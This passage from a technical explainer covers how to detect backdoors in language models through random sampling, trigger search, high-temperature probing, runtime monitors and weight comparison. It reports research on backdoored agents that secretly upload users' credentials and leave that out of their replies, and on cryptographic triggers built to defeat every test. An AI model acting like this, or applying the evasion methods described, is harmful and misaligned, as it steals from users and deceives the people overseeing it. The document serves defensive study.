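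The tester could also put many phrases into each prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens contains almost 10,000 overlapping three-token phrases, so 10,000 such prompts could cover nearly 100 million, which is still less than a millionth of the 125 trillion possible phrases. A trigger that the attacker trained at the start of the prompt, like Khilar's, might not work in the middle of a long list.

Finding nothing is much better evidence when a sample covers most of the population. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city, where hearing of none from 99% of residents is stronger evidence that there were none than hearing of none from only 10%. A tester can never try close to 99% of possible prompts.

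Using earlier answers to choose the next prompt doesn't help a tester find the trigger if the tampered copy answers just as an honest copy would whenever the trigger is absent. Until a prompt includes the trigger, the tester sees the same answers, and so sends the same prompts, as when testing an honest copy. Srivastava proves a version of this for triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs. However the tester chooses the prompts, each one has the same probability p of containing the trigger, so the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is at most np.

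Srivastava's proof concerns a worst case, and the paper states that the proof does not show that typical trained models behave this way. Directed searches sometimes succeed because real triggers usually have some structure and a tampered model's ordinary behavior may contain hints.

### Conditions that never occur in testing

In all these formulas, p is the trigger rate among the tester's prompts, and it can be exactly zero. For example, if a backdoor's trigger is a date next January and every test prompt carries today's date or no date, the trigger will never appear, however many prompts the tester runs. The same is true of a trigger that requires a tool the tester never gave the model or a language the tester never tried. The tester can still calculate 3/n after a clean run, but the result applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

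Srivastava therefore separates the trigger rate in testing from the trigger rate in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose developers tested it on data with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region drives through snow on almost every trip. No attacker is involved. The average over the test data is accurate, but it gives very little information about that customer's risk.

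Suppose half of a client's prompts contain a trigger that never appeared in testing, and every triggered answer is harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is then 50% for the tampered copy and 0% for an honest one. Both copies gave the tester the same answers, so the tester has to give both the same estimate, and that estimate must be at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. Srivastava proves a general minimum for the expected error:

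error ≥ (qL/4) × (1 − p)ⁿ

Here q is the trigger rate in use, and L is the difference in average harm between triggered and other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example the formula gives 12.5 points, which is lower than 25 because the general proof is not exact. An error of 12.5 points is still far too large for a safety claim.

The tester can partly fix this problem by listing the conditions that matter and testing each one, but this only covers conditions the tester thinks of, and each one gets fewer prompts. If the tester divides 10,000 prompts among 20 languages, each language gets 500, and finding no differences in a language puts an upper limit of 0.6% on their rate there. If the backdoor might also depend on which of ten tools is available, each of the 200 combinations gets 50 prompts, and the limit rises to about 6%.

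### When an attacker chooses the input

Even an accurate estimate of the trigger rate in ordinary use can be a poor measure of risk. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that the company did not use in training and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers instructions for slightly altering their applications, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them.

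Backdoored applications have to be extremely rare in the bank's data, or the bank's accuracy check might expose them. Every application from people who buy the service contains the trigger.

The average rate measures how often ordinary users will set off the payload by accident. If p is one in a million and a service handles a million requests a day, this happens about once a day. But someone who knows the trigger can send it a hundred times in a minute, or once, when the payload would do the most damage. Those requests set off the payload at the attack success rate, which can be close to 1.00 however small p is. The attacker may not need to be a user, since they could put the trigger in a web page or document that someone else's model will read.

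A careful attacker has good reason to keep p low, because each accidental activation could expose the backdoor. We should therefore expect a low rate in ordinary traffic from a deliberate backdoor as well as from a harmless rare error.

Christiano and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assumption. They study a defender who receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then has to build a backdoor for it. They explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Someone who publishes a tampered copy of a model can choose the trigger.

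### Side effects on ordinary prompts

The argument so far assumes that a tampered copy matches an honest one wherever the trigger is absent. This can be exactly true. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier that checks each input for a valid digital signature and gives the same output as the original unless it finds one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester who queries both versions can find an input on which they differ.

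The side effects of fine-tuning can give a tester a much better chance. Suppose that on every untriggered prompt, the total variation distance between the two copies' answers is at most τ. The limit on detection then becomes

α + n(p + τ)

If an untampered copy answers "Lima" with probability 0.970 and the tampered copy with probability 0.969, the distance on that prompt is about 0.001. With differences of this size on all 10,000 prompts, nτ is 10, so the formula no longer rules out detection.

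Telling 0.970 from 0.969 by counting answers would take about 180,000 answers to the same question, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tester who sees token probabilities, as in log-probability tracking, may need only a few queries if the noise between runs is small.

But such a test does not reveal the trigger. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, from the single letter "x" to a prompt of 33 tokens, none of them chosen to match the changes they were looking for. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%, the prompts averaged around 91%, and the longest did only about one point better than "x". Because almost any prompt can be used to detect a change, a shift in the answer to "x" gives the tester very little information about which inputs the fine-tuning targeted.

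Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate further.

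LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments. It may be easier to detect in practice than it was here, because Chauvin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, which is low for LoRA.

For the 4-bit candidate, rounding is a larger obstacle. In Khilar's experiments, harmless fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. Rounding to 4 bits in blocks of 32 changes them by about 8%, by a rough calculation. The effects on the answers differ less than these figures suggest, because rounding errors point in all directions and partly cancel out, while the changes from fine-tuning tend to reinforce each other. But a shift from 0.970 to 0.969 could easily come from rounding alone.

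With a million queries, the tester could measure the candidate's probability for "Lima" very precisely but still not know whether rounding or fine-tuning had shifted it. Numerical noise varies from run to run and averages out, but the rounding errors are fixed in the file. To judge whether the shift is unusual, the tester needs several 4-bit copies of the original model, made in different ways and with no further fine-tuning, and can flag the candidate only if its shift falls outside their range.

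## Searching for the trigger instead of sampling

A tester who designs prompts instead of sampling them at random may be able to make the trigger more common among them, in which case the limits on random sampling do not apply. Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts but in one in 20 designed prompts. About 60 designed prompts would then give a 95% chance of including the trigger, compared with about 3 million ordinary ones. The tester does not need to know the trigger, but does need to guess what kind of thing it might be.

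### Varying dates, languages and tools

Triggers that researchers have already built are a sensible place to start a search. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier backdoored models that responded to the stated year or to news headlines from after their training cutoff. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examines models that respond to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, to two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, or to a fixed string at the end of the prompt.

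The tester can list possible values for each kind of condition and combine them at random. If the lists contain 18 years, 20 languages and 10 tools, and each of 10,000 prompts uses one random value from each list, a trigger that needs only a particular year appears in about 560 prompts on average. A trigger that needs a particular year and language appears in about 28. If it also needs a particular tool, it appears in about three, and has a 94% chance of appearing at least once.

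Varying more conditions at once does not reduce these numbers, because a trigger that depends only on the year works in any language and on any topic. The search takes many tests only when the trigger itself combines many conditions. It fails when the tester's list omits one of those conditions.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, but not when the user merely brings up the subject. A tester who varied the topic but not the tone would probably miss this behavior. Another model takes a political slant only if the prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a position on policy.

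Testers can hand some of this work to another model. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an investigator agent, a language model instructed to find another model's planted behavior. Its black-box tools let it write the first words of an answer for the target to continue, pose as different kinds of user, and ask for plain text completion instead of a chat reply. It can also use Petri, a program that expands short instructions into long conversations with the target. An agent like this can try far more situations than a person could, but it is still limited to the situations it comes up with.

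### An agent that waits for a date

Pallakonda and colleagues built a backdoor that varying the date should catch. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with about four and eight billion weights, to carry out software tasks by running commands on the user's computer. When the system message (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation) gives a date before 2026, the agent runs the command the task calls for. When the date is in 2026, it also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers trained three versions of each size, each in a different way.

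On 1,000 requests with a 2026 date, all six models attempted the upload at least 99.6% of the time, and none of their replies mentioned it. The fine-tuning caused this omission, since the base model, given the same upload in its conversation history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. A tester who compared only the text of the replies, and not the commands, could therefore set off the backdoor on every prompt and see nothing unusual.

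For a user whose software always states the current date, the trigger rate was zero through 2025 and 100% from the start of 2026. A tester in 2025 who set the date a year ahead would very likely have seen the upload on the first coding task.

Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. For comparison they trained a clean fine-tune of each size, using the same recipe and only the harmless half of the data. The average scores were:

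| Model size | Original | Clean fine-tune | Backdoored versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 to 46.2 |
| 8 billion weights | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 to 56.1 |

The average scores don't reveal the backdoor, but scores on individual benchmarks differ more. On one set of programming problems, the smaller clean fine-tune scored 11.1 and the backdoored versions scored 29.4 to 34.0. On a test of social bias, the larger clean fine-tune scored 92.3 and one backdoored version scored 84.6. The backdoored models score higher on some benchmarks and lower on others, and with only one clean fine-tune of each size, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance in training. The paper's claim that the attack "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks" is therefore a little too strong, but the results do show that a tester could not use these scores to pick out the backdoored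 models.

In the running example, the same scores would be suspicious because the candidate is supposed to be the original at lower precision. The smaller backdoored models lost about six points on average against their original, and the larger ones gained 16 to 18 points on a difficult science test. An equivalence test would detect changes of that size. They aren't suspicious in SilentCall because its hypothetical attacker publishes the agent as a new fine-tune, which nobody expects to match the original. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that people who repackage models in formats such as GGUF could also add a backdoor, but they did not try to build one that would pass as a plain quantized copy.

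They tested four ways of detecting the backdoor, which differ mostly in what the defender must have.

| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls, before they run | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| High-temperature probing | A copy of the model to run, and a way to recognize the payload | Flagged all six backdoored models and neither clean fine-tune |
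| Weight audit | The original's weights, and the training recipe | The backdoored models had moved 1.46 to 2.20 times as far from the original as the clean fine-tunes |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | Four benchmarks, and the training recipe | Could not separate backdoored from clean |

The runtime monitor screens every tool call with a small classifier and passes the calls rated as critical to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. The classifier alone also caught every upload, but it flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. All 3,181 uploads in the test used the same command, so the result shows that the monitor detects one payload in many settings but is little evidence about other payloads. The monitor works during use, when the trigger may already have arrived. It would not help against a payload like that of Khilar's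 model, which agrees with a false statement and makes no tool call.

The weight audit depends on a clean fine-tune made with the same training recipe as the suspect model. A publisher can misstate that recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how inaccurate it can be before the audit fails. The safety and factuality benchmarks missed the backdoor because they measure average behavior. On the truthfulness test, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of the clean fine-tune.

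The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, one payload and one trigger. It calls for a test that varies the context, tools and temperature, and probes more intensively wherever the model's behavior begins to shift. How to build such a test is an open question.

### Sampling at high temperature

The sampling argument also assumes that a tampered copy behaves like an honest one whenever the trigger is absent. High-temperature probing exploits a weakness in this assumption rather than searching for the trigger.

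A language model gives each token a raw score ℓ and picks the token with a probability proportional to e^(ℓ/T), where T is the temperature. With only two possible tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would replace the odds between them with their square root, so a model that begins the malicious command at odds of 1 to 10,000 would begin it at 1 to 100. The increase is usually smaller in a real model because thousands of other unlikely tokens also gain probability. Once the model has started a command it learned word for word, though, each following token is probably close to certain, so the higher temperature seldom changes the rest of the command.

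Pallakonda and colleagues gave the backdoored models 1,000 requests with dates before 2026, and repeated the set ten times at each higher temperature. When the models always picked the most likely token, they made the upload on 0% to 0.6% of requests. The rate rose to 1.0% to 2.5% at temperature 1.5, and to 2.1% to 4.1% at temperature 2. The clean fine-tunes never made the upload in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester would need about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once.

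Five of the six models also leaked at the lowest setting, at rates of 0.2% to 0.6%. A tester who ran 10,000 coding tasks of this kind and logged every command would expect to see 20 to 60 uploads from each of them, with no trigger and no change of temperature. In a separate experiment, 25 of 63 working backdoors fired more often, on over 2% of untriggered prompts. Random sampling can therefore find some poorly made backdoors, although it can miss well-made ones.

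A tester would find the probing harder than the researchers did, because they recognized the payload by searching for a string they had planted. They suggest the monitor's classifier could replace this search, but did not test this. At the false-alarm rates in the table, the full monitor would flag about 17 of every 1,000 legitimate calls, alongside 20 to 40 real uploads, which is few enough for a person to read through. The true number of false alarms would probably be higher, because high temperature degrades everything the model does. One of the larger models made the right tool call on 90% of untriggered requests at the lowest temperature and 69% at temperature 2.

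The test requests also came from the same collection as the attacker's training data, with the same kinds of task and the same command-line tool. A tester who never gave the model such a tool would see no uploads at any temperature.

Detection also depends on the payload. An upload to an unknown server is easy to recognize, but wrong answers are harder to attribute to tampering because an untampered copy also gives them at high temperature. Suppose an untampered copy wrongly agrees with the user on 12% of questions and a tampered copy on 14%. Distinguishing those rates with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection takes about 3,500 answers from each model. That many answers is practical to collect, but 4-bit rounding alone could cause a two-percentage-point gap.

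An attacker can also reduce the leak. One training variant penalized the smaller model for making the upload without the trigger. Its rate of doing so at temperature 2 was 2.1% with the penalty, compared with 3.0% without it. The experiments do not show how far a more determined attacker could suppress the leak.

### Triggers that work in part

Searching for a trigger is much easier if phrases close to it also work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and even a vertical bar alone could do so. An eight-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while a Phi model was less sensitive to fragments. Sensitivity to fragments showed no clear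 pattern by model size or training method.

These differences determine whether a search is feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are over 300 billion trillion five-token phrases. If one correct token is enough, a tester can try every token in 50,000 prompts. If the model needs any three of the five tokens, in any order, 60 of the 125 trillion three-token phrases work, so random guessing would take about two trillion prompts on average.

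*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If both findings hold for the candidate, a tester could try an entire 50,000-token vocabulary in five prompts of 10,000 tokens each. An honest copy may also respond oddly to such a list, so the tester would have to compare the two models' answers.

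An attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore near-misses. Khilar did so with decoys, and Haselhorst and colleagues did so in their own backdoored models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that triggers protected this way may escape even Microsoft's scanner, which works from the model's files.

Sometimes a tester can get a model to output its trigger without having to guess it. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted backdoored models with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the models often output whole training examples, including the trigger. This works only if the model has memorized those examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in their own backdoored model.

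### Letting earlier answers guide the search

A tester can also use partial triggers to improve guesses step by step. If adding one word makes an odd answer slightly more likely, the tester can keep that word and try another. A program can repeat this for thousands of rounds, especially if it has access to token probabilities, which show changes too small to alter the text. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) mentions an existing method that searches for prompts that cause rare failures, and notes that it needs a lot of computation. If partial triggers have no effect, the program can't tell which guesses are closer to the full trigger.

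The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested guided search under conditions that favored the searchers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received the model's weights, all the target outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could use a high-end graphics processor for up to two days.

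The organizers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones, and the other score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given a proposed trigger. The winning team scored 0.987 on forcing the target outputs but only 0.167 on recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because some word sequences match by chance. The entrants had found inputs that produced nearly every target, but almost none were the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a participant's later account, questions whether such methods are suitable for reliable audits.

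A tester in the running example might not need to find the trigger the attacker intended. Any input on which the candidate uploads credentials and an honest copy does not proves a difference. However, an optimized input can often force a strange output from an untampered model, so the tester has to try it on the original as well. The bigger problem is that the entrants knew which outputs to look for, whereas a tester who does not know the payload has no target output to search for.

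The models in the competition were small, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, and the result is three years old. Later results for detection in general are only modestly better. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors teams submitted for language models in the October 2024 round of the TrojAI programme scored below 0.6 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In their final report, from February 2026, they still call detecting poisoned language models a challenging problem.

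### A trigger that no efficient search can find

Better search methods may find many of these triggers. There is also a proof that some triggers will defeat every efficient method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and colleagues start from a definition. Let h be a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ a model from the attacker's procedure. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient testing procedure A that can only query the model it is given,

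|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

A outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. The security parameter n determines the length of the secret keys, among other things. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The expression on the right is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. So any efficient test flags models with a backdoor almost exactly as often as models without one.

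Under this definition, the tester gets one model at a time. The theorem also covers a tester who can query the original and the backdoored version side by side, as in the running example. Even this tester cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two versions differ.

The proof uses digital signatures, which normally show that a message came from a particular sender. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible.

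The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message, which includes the output that the attacker wants, and another part as a possible signature:

h̃(x) = the attacker's choice, if x contains a valid signature

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Suppose someone had an efficient method for finding an input on which h and h̃ differ. By construction, that input must contain a valid signature. A forger with only the verification key could build h̃, run the method on it, answer its queries and read the forged signature off the result. If forging signatures is infeasible, no such method exists.

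The chance of detecting this backdoor therefore has the same kind of limit as in random sampling, where α is again the false-alarm rate:

P(reject the tampered copy) ≤ α + P(the tester forges a signature)

For random sampling, the last term was np, where n was the number of prompts, and a tester could increase it by sending more prompts or guessing better. Here the term remains negligible for every efficient strategy, even one that uses each answer to choose the next prompt.

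### How much the theorem assumes

A tester with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature, so the theorem holds only for testers with limited computing power. It also depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove it. The construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so breaking one scheme would not remove the threat.

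These assumptions are largely unnecessary for hiding a backdoor from a tester who can only send prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler backdoor that activates when the input passes a secret check, which a given input passes with probability 2^(−n). This works like a password of n random bits. A wrong guess gets a normal answer and rules out only that guess, so a tester who makes q guesses finds the password with probability at most q/2^n. With a 128-bit password, a tester who made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding it.

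Someone who can read the backdoored model might find a password in it, but a model that checks signatures contains only the verification key, which cannot be used to create a signature. Even with a full description of that model, no efficient procedure can find an input on which it differs from the original. A tester who found one of the attacker's triggered inputs in a log could show that the two versions differ on that input, but could not use it to make new ones.

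An expert who reads the model itself might well recognize the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide its signature check. For some simple kinds of model, they have a separate construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights.

The backdoor also has to be built for this purpose, because a signature check must be exact. Khilar's model and SilentCall learned their conditions from examples, which produces an approximate rule that may respond to fragments or leak at high temperature. The theorem allows the attacker to add parts to the network, but a candidate presented as a copy of a known model must have matrices of the same sizes as the original's. The attacker would have to fit the check into the existing weights, and the theorem does not show that this is possible.

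A hosted service has no such constraint, because its operator can run the check in ordinary software before the prompt reaches the model. A customer who sees only answers could not detect this. The theorem therefore matters more in practice to customers of hosted services than to people who download a model file.

Finally, Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result for models that output a class or a single number, such as a loan decision. A language model outputs text, and its input has no unimportant final digits where one could hide a signature.

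### An extension to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a language-model backdoor whose trigger is hidden in the wording of a prompt through steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The delivered system contains an honest language model and a malicious one. The system tries to decode a hidden message from each prompt, and the malicious model takes over if the message is the attacker's secret code. The paper suggests typos as an example, with the normal spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit code would take 128 words, and no list of suspicious phrases would contain it.

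They prove that no efficient algorithm can detect this backdoor, even with the weights. That covers a black-box tester too, since anyone with the weights can also run prompts. The proof needs several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.
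- A suitable method of steganography exists for prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues assume one and do not build it.
- Honest developers also scramble their models in this way before release.

The delivered system contains a long number. In the backdoored version, the attacker generates this number from the secret code with a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. The malicious model runs only when given a code that generates the number. If the number were truly random, almost certainly no code would generate it, so the malicious model could never run and the system would always behave like the honest model. After scrambling, nobody could efficiently tell the two apart. Since the attacker's number can't be efficiently distinguished from a random one, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored version from the honest model either.

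Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The last assumption does not fit the running example well, because the original's weights are public and unscrambled, and a scrambled candidate would look nothing like them. The language-model version also lacks signatures, so anyone who extracted the code from one triggered prompt could use it in others. A defender could pass prompts through another language model that corrects typos, which would destroy the code in the illustration. Kalavasis and colleagues expect that modified attacks could get around such fixes.

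### Which triggers a search can find

A search's success depends mainly on how many possible triggers there are and whether a nearly correct guess has any visible effect. The rough numbers below are based on the lists of years, languages and tools above, and on the assumption that the payload is easy to recognize.

| Trigger | Prompts for a good chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| A year on the tester's list | About 50 |
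| A listed year, language and tool together | About 11,000 |
| A phrase of which any single token works | At most about 50,000 |
| Two words from a list of 10,000, with no effect from near-misses | About 100 million |
| Any four-token phrase, with no effect from near-misses | Millions of trillions |
| A random 128-bit code or a valid signature | More than anyone could run |

A failed search can still support a claim about the conditions it covered. If the tester runs about 560 prompts for each listed year and sees no difference, the rate of visible differences is at most about 0.5%, with 95% confidence for each year separately. This would rule out a SilentCall-style backdoor set to one of those years if the prompts were coding tasks with a command-line tool and the tester compared the commands.

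The result has almost no bearing on exact-phrase triggers. An attacker doesn't need cryptography to use one, since Khilar's decoys are enough to stop at least some close variants of a four-token trigger from working.

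## What comparing weights with the original adds

A tester who can compare the candidate's weights with the original's can sometimes rule out every trigger at once, even though no search can try every phrase. The weights determine how a model responds to every input, including untested ones, so if the two sets are identical, the tester hardly needs prompts. If they differ, the difference may contain signs of the payload, or even of the trigger.

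### When every weight matches

A model's answer depends on more than its weights. A prompt template wraps the user's message in markers and standing instructions, a tokenizer splits the result into tokens, and the code carries out the arithmetic. Write W for the weights, c for all these other parts and x for the user's input. The token probabilities are a function of the three:

probabilities = F(W, c, x)

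If the candidate and the original have the same W and the same c, F gives the same probabilities for every x, including prompts that contain a trigger date next January, a 128-bit password or a digital signature that no efficient search could find. This argument does not depend on the trigger rate, so it supports the claim that the two versions match on every x, which no number of sampled prompts could do.

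The check also takes minutes for a model with eight billion weights, because a program only has to read both sets of weights once and compare the numbers. The program should compare them matrix by matrix, not file by file, so that a resharded or converted copy can pass, and it should confirm that the candidate has no extra matrices. Even when all the weights match, numerical noise can make the two copies give slightly different probabilities.

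Equal weights do not rule out a change in c. A GGUF file usually includes a tokenizer and a prompt template, and the template is a small program that can contain conditions. A template that added an instruction to agree with the user whenever a message began with "Quartz ledger:" would imitate Khilar's backdoor without changing any weights. The tester can also compare the tokenizers and templates exactly, or run the candidate's weights with the original's tokenizer and template.

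A match also shows only that the two models are the same. If the developer's release contains a backdoor or an accidental shortcut, every exact copy contains it too.

The weights of the 4-bit candidate in the running example cannot match those of the 16-bit original. But if the publisher names the program, version, settings and sample text used to make the file, the tester can quantize the original in the same way and compare the stored whole numbers and scaling factors. If they all match, the candidate's weights are a 4-bit copy of the original with no other changes. If they don't, or if the candidate is a fine-tune that is supposed to differ, the tester has to find out how the difference affects the model's behavior.

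### How to read a weight difference

The tester starts by subtracting one matrix from the other:

ΔW = W(candidate) − W(original)

A weight matrix W in a language model multiplies a list of numbers, m, to produce another list, Wm. Changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔW·m to the original matrix's output for the same m. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, and a single entry means very little on its own.

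Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the difference into simpler pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For an input m, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ to the output, where v₁·m measures how well the input matches the pattern. If σ₁ is 3, the piece adds 0.03u₁ for an ordinary prompt with v₁·m = 0.01 and 2.4u₁ for a trigger with v₁·m = 0.8. A tester who sends only ordinary prompts sees almost no effect from this piece, but v₁, σ₁ and u₁ are in the weights whether or not anyone sends the trigger.

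The output direction u is a list of numbers, so the tester next translates it into words. A language model stores one vector e for each token in its vocabulary and scores possible next tokens by multiplying these vectors with its final internal state. The tester can score u in the same way, by computing e·u for every token. If "whale", "whales" and "ocean" score highest, the fine-tuning probably taught the model to write about whales under some condition. This helps identify the payload. To look for the trigger, the tester can check which input tokens the changed matrices respond to most strongly.

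A high score may still have nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly a weight difference acts on them, for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, and the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the ranking measures is therefore a property of the original. The remedy is to make several clean fine-tunes and ask how unusual each token's score is by comparison:

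z = (score in the candidate − average score in the clean fine-tunes) / their standard deviation

Suppose one token scores 5.0 in the candidate, and clean fine-tunes average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 0.4, which is unremarkable. Another token scores 2.0, but clean fine-tunes average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 6. Khilar ran the method with and without this comparison to clean fine-tunes on three models. The method found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

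### Finding the payload

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests how well a language model can interpret such a difference. In the paper's scenario, a team pays a supplier to fine-tune a small model for writing code. When a prompt contains a secret project name, such as "the Beech trial", the backdoored model writes code that contacts the wrong server. A request meant for billing.northwind.test goes to billing.northwind.invalid.

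A script condenses the weight difference into one page with two tables. The first lists the tokens closest to the strongest output directions. For the second, the script runs the last layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each text position separately, on the stored vectors of 115 tokens from sample answers. It does this with the old weights and then the new ones, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. For one backdoored model, the page showed that fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect.

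GPT-6 Astra then read each page together with a short brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common backdoors are. If one fine-tune in 100 had a backdoor of this kind, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

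GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief said that the customer had asked for the redirect. This matters because comparing weights can show what changed but not whether anyone wanted the change.

The method worked much less well on payloads that Bulut had not designed it for:

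| Payload | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid, the main test | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the server's name | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, so the second table, which covers an MLP, was empty. This is a limit of the page, not of adapters in general.

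A simple script that looked for a new word in the server's name also caught 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Bulut could not show that the language model was better overall. Most of the benefit comes from the page, which turns millions of numbers into a row that a person or a short program can understand.

A check that took less compute found more. Bulut gave both models six ordinary coding tasks with the correct answers already filled in, and recorded where the fine-tuned model gave a token other than the correct one at least twice the probability that the original did. This takes six runs per model and no trigger. From a page of these results, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. It also flagged one of 160 clean full fine-tunes and one of 48 clean adapters. For full fine-tunes, the difference between 46 and the other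 check's 40 could be chance (p = 0.07), but for adapters the advantage is clear.

The check works because the backdoor changes the models' probabilities even without the trigger, making "invalid" more likely where the model should write "test". The models almost never wrote the wrong address without the trigger, so a tester who read only their answers would have seen nothing. A customer of a hosted service could also find the change if the service reported probabilities for a supplied text. However, all six tasks involved web addresses, and a tester who asked about capital cities would have been much less likely to see it.

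### Finding the trigger

Bulut's page cannot show the trigger, because it describes what the fine-tuned model writes and not the condition under which it writes it. Khilar's method works from the input side. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes the token's internal representation x at a given layer, measured on the trusted original, and multiplies it by the weight difference:

s(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

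The double bars stand for the length of the result. If fine-tuning made "ledger" a trigger, the changed matrices should respond to that token unusually strongly. Khilar tests for this without running the suspect model. The method averages s over the matrices in one part of a layer and converts the average into a z-score using at least five clean fine-tunes. It repeats this for several early layers, keeps each token's highest z-score and reports the highest-scoring token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

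For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. The training data also contained decoys, so the method was not just finding any phrase that appeared at the start of training examples.

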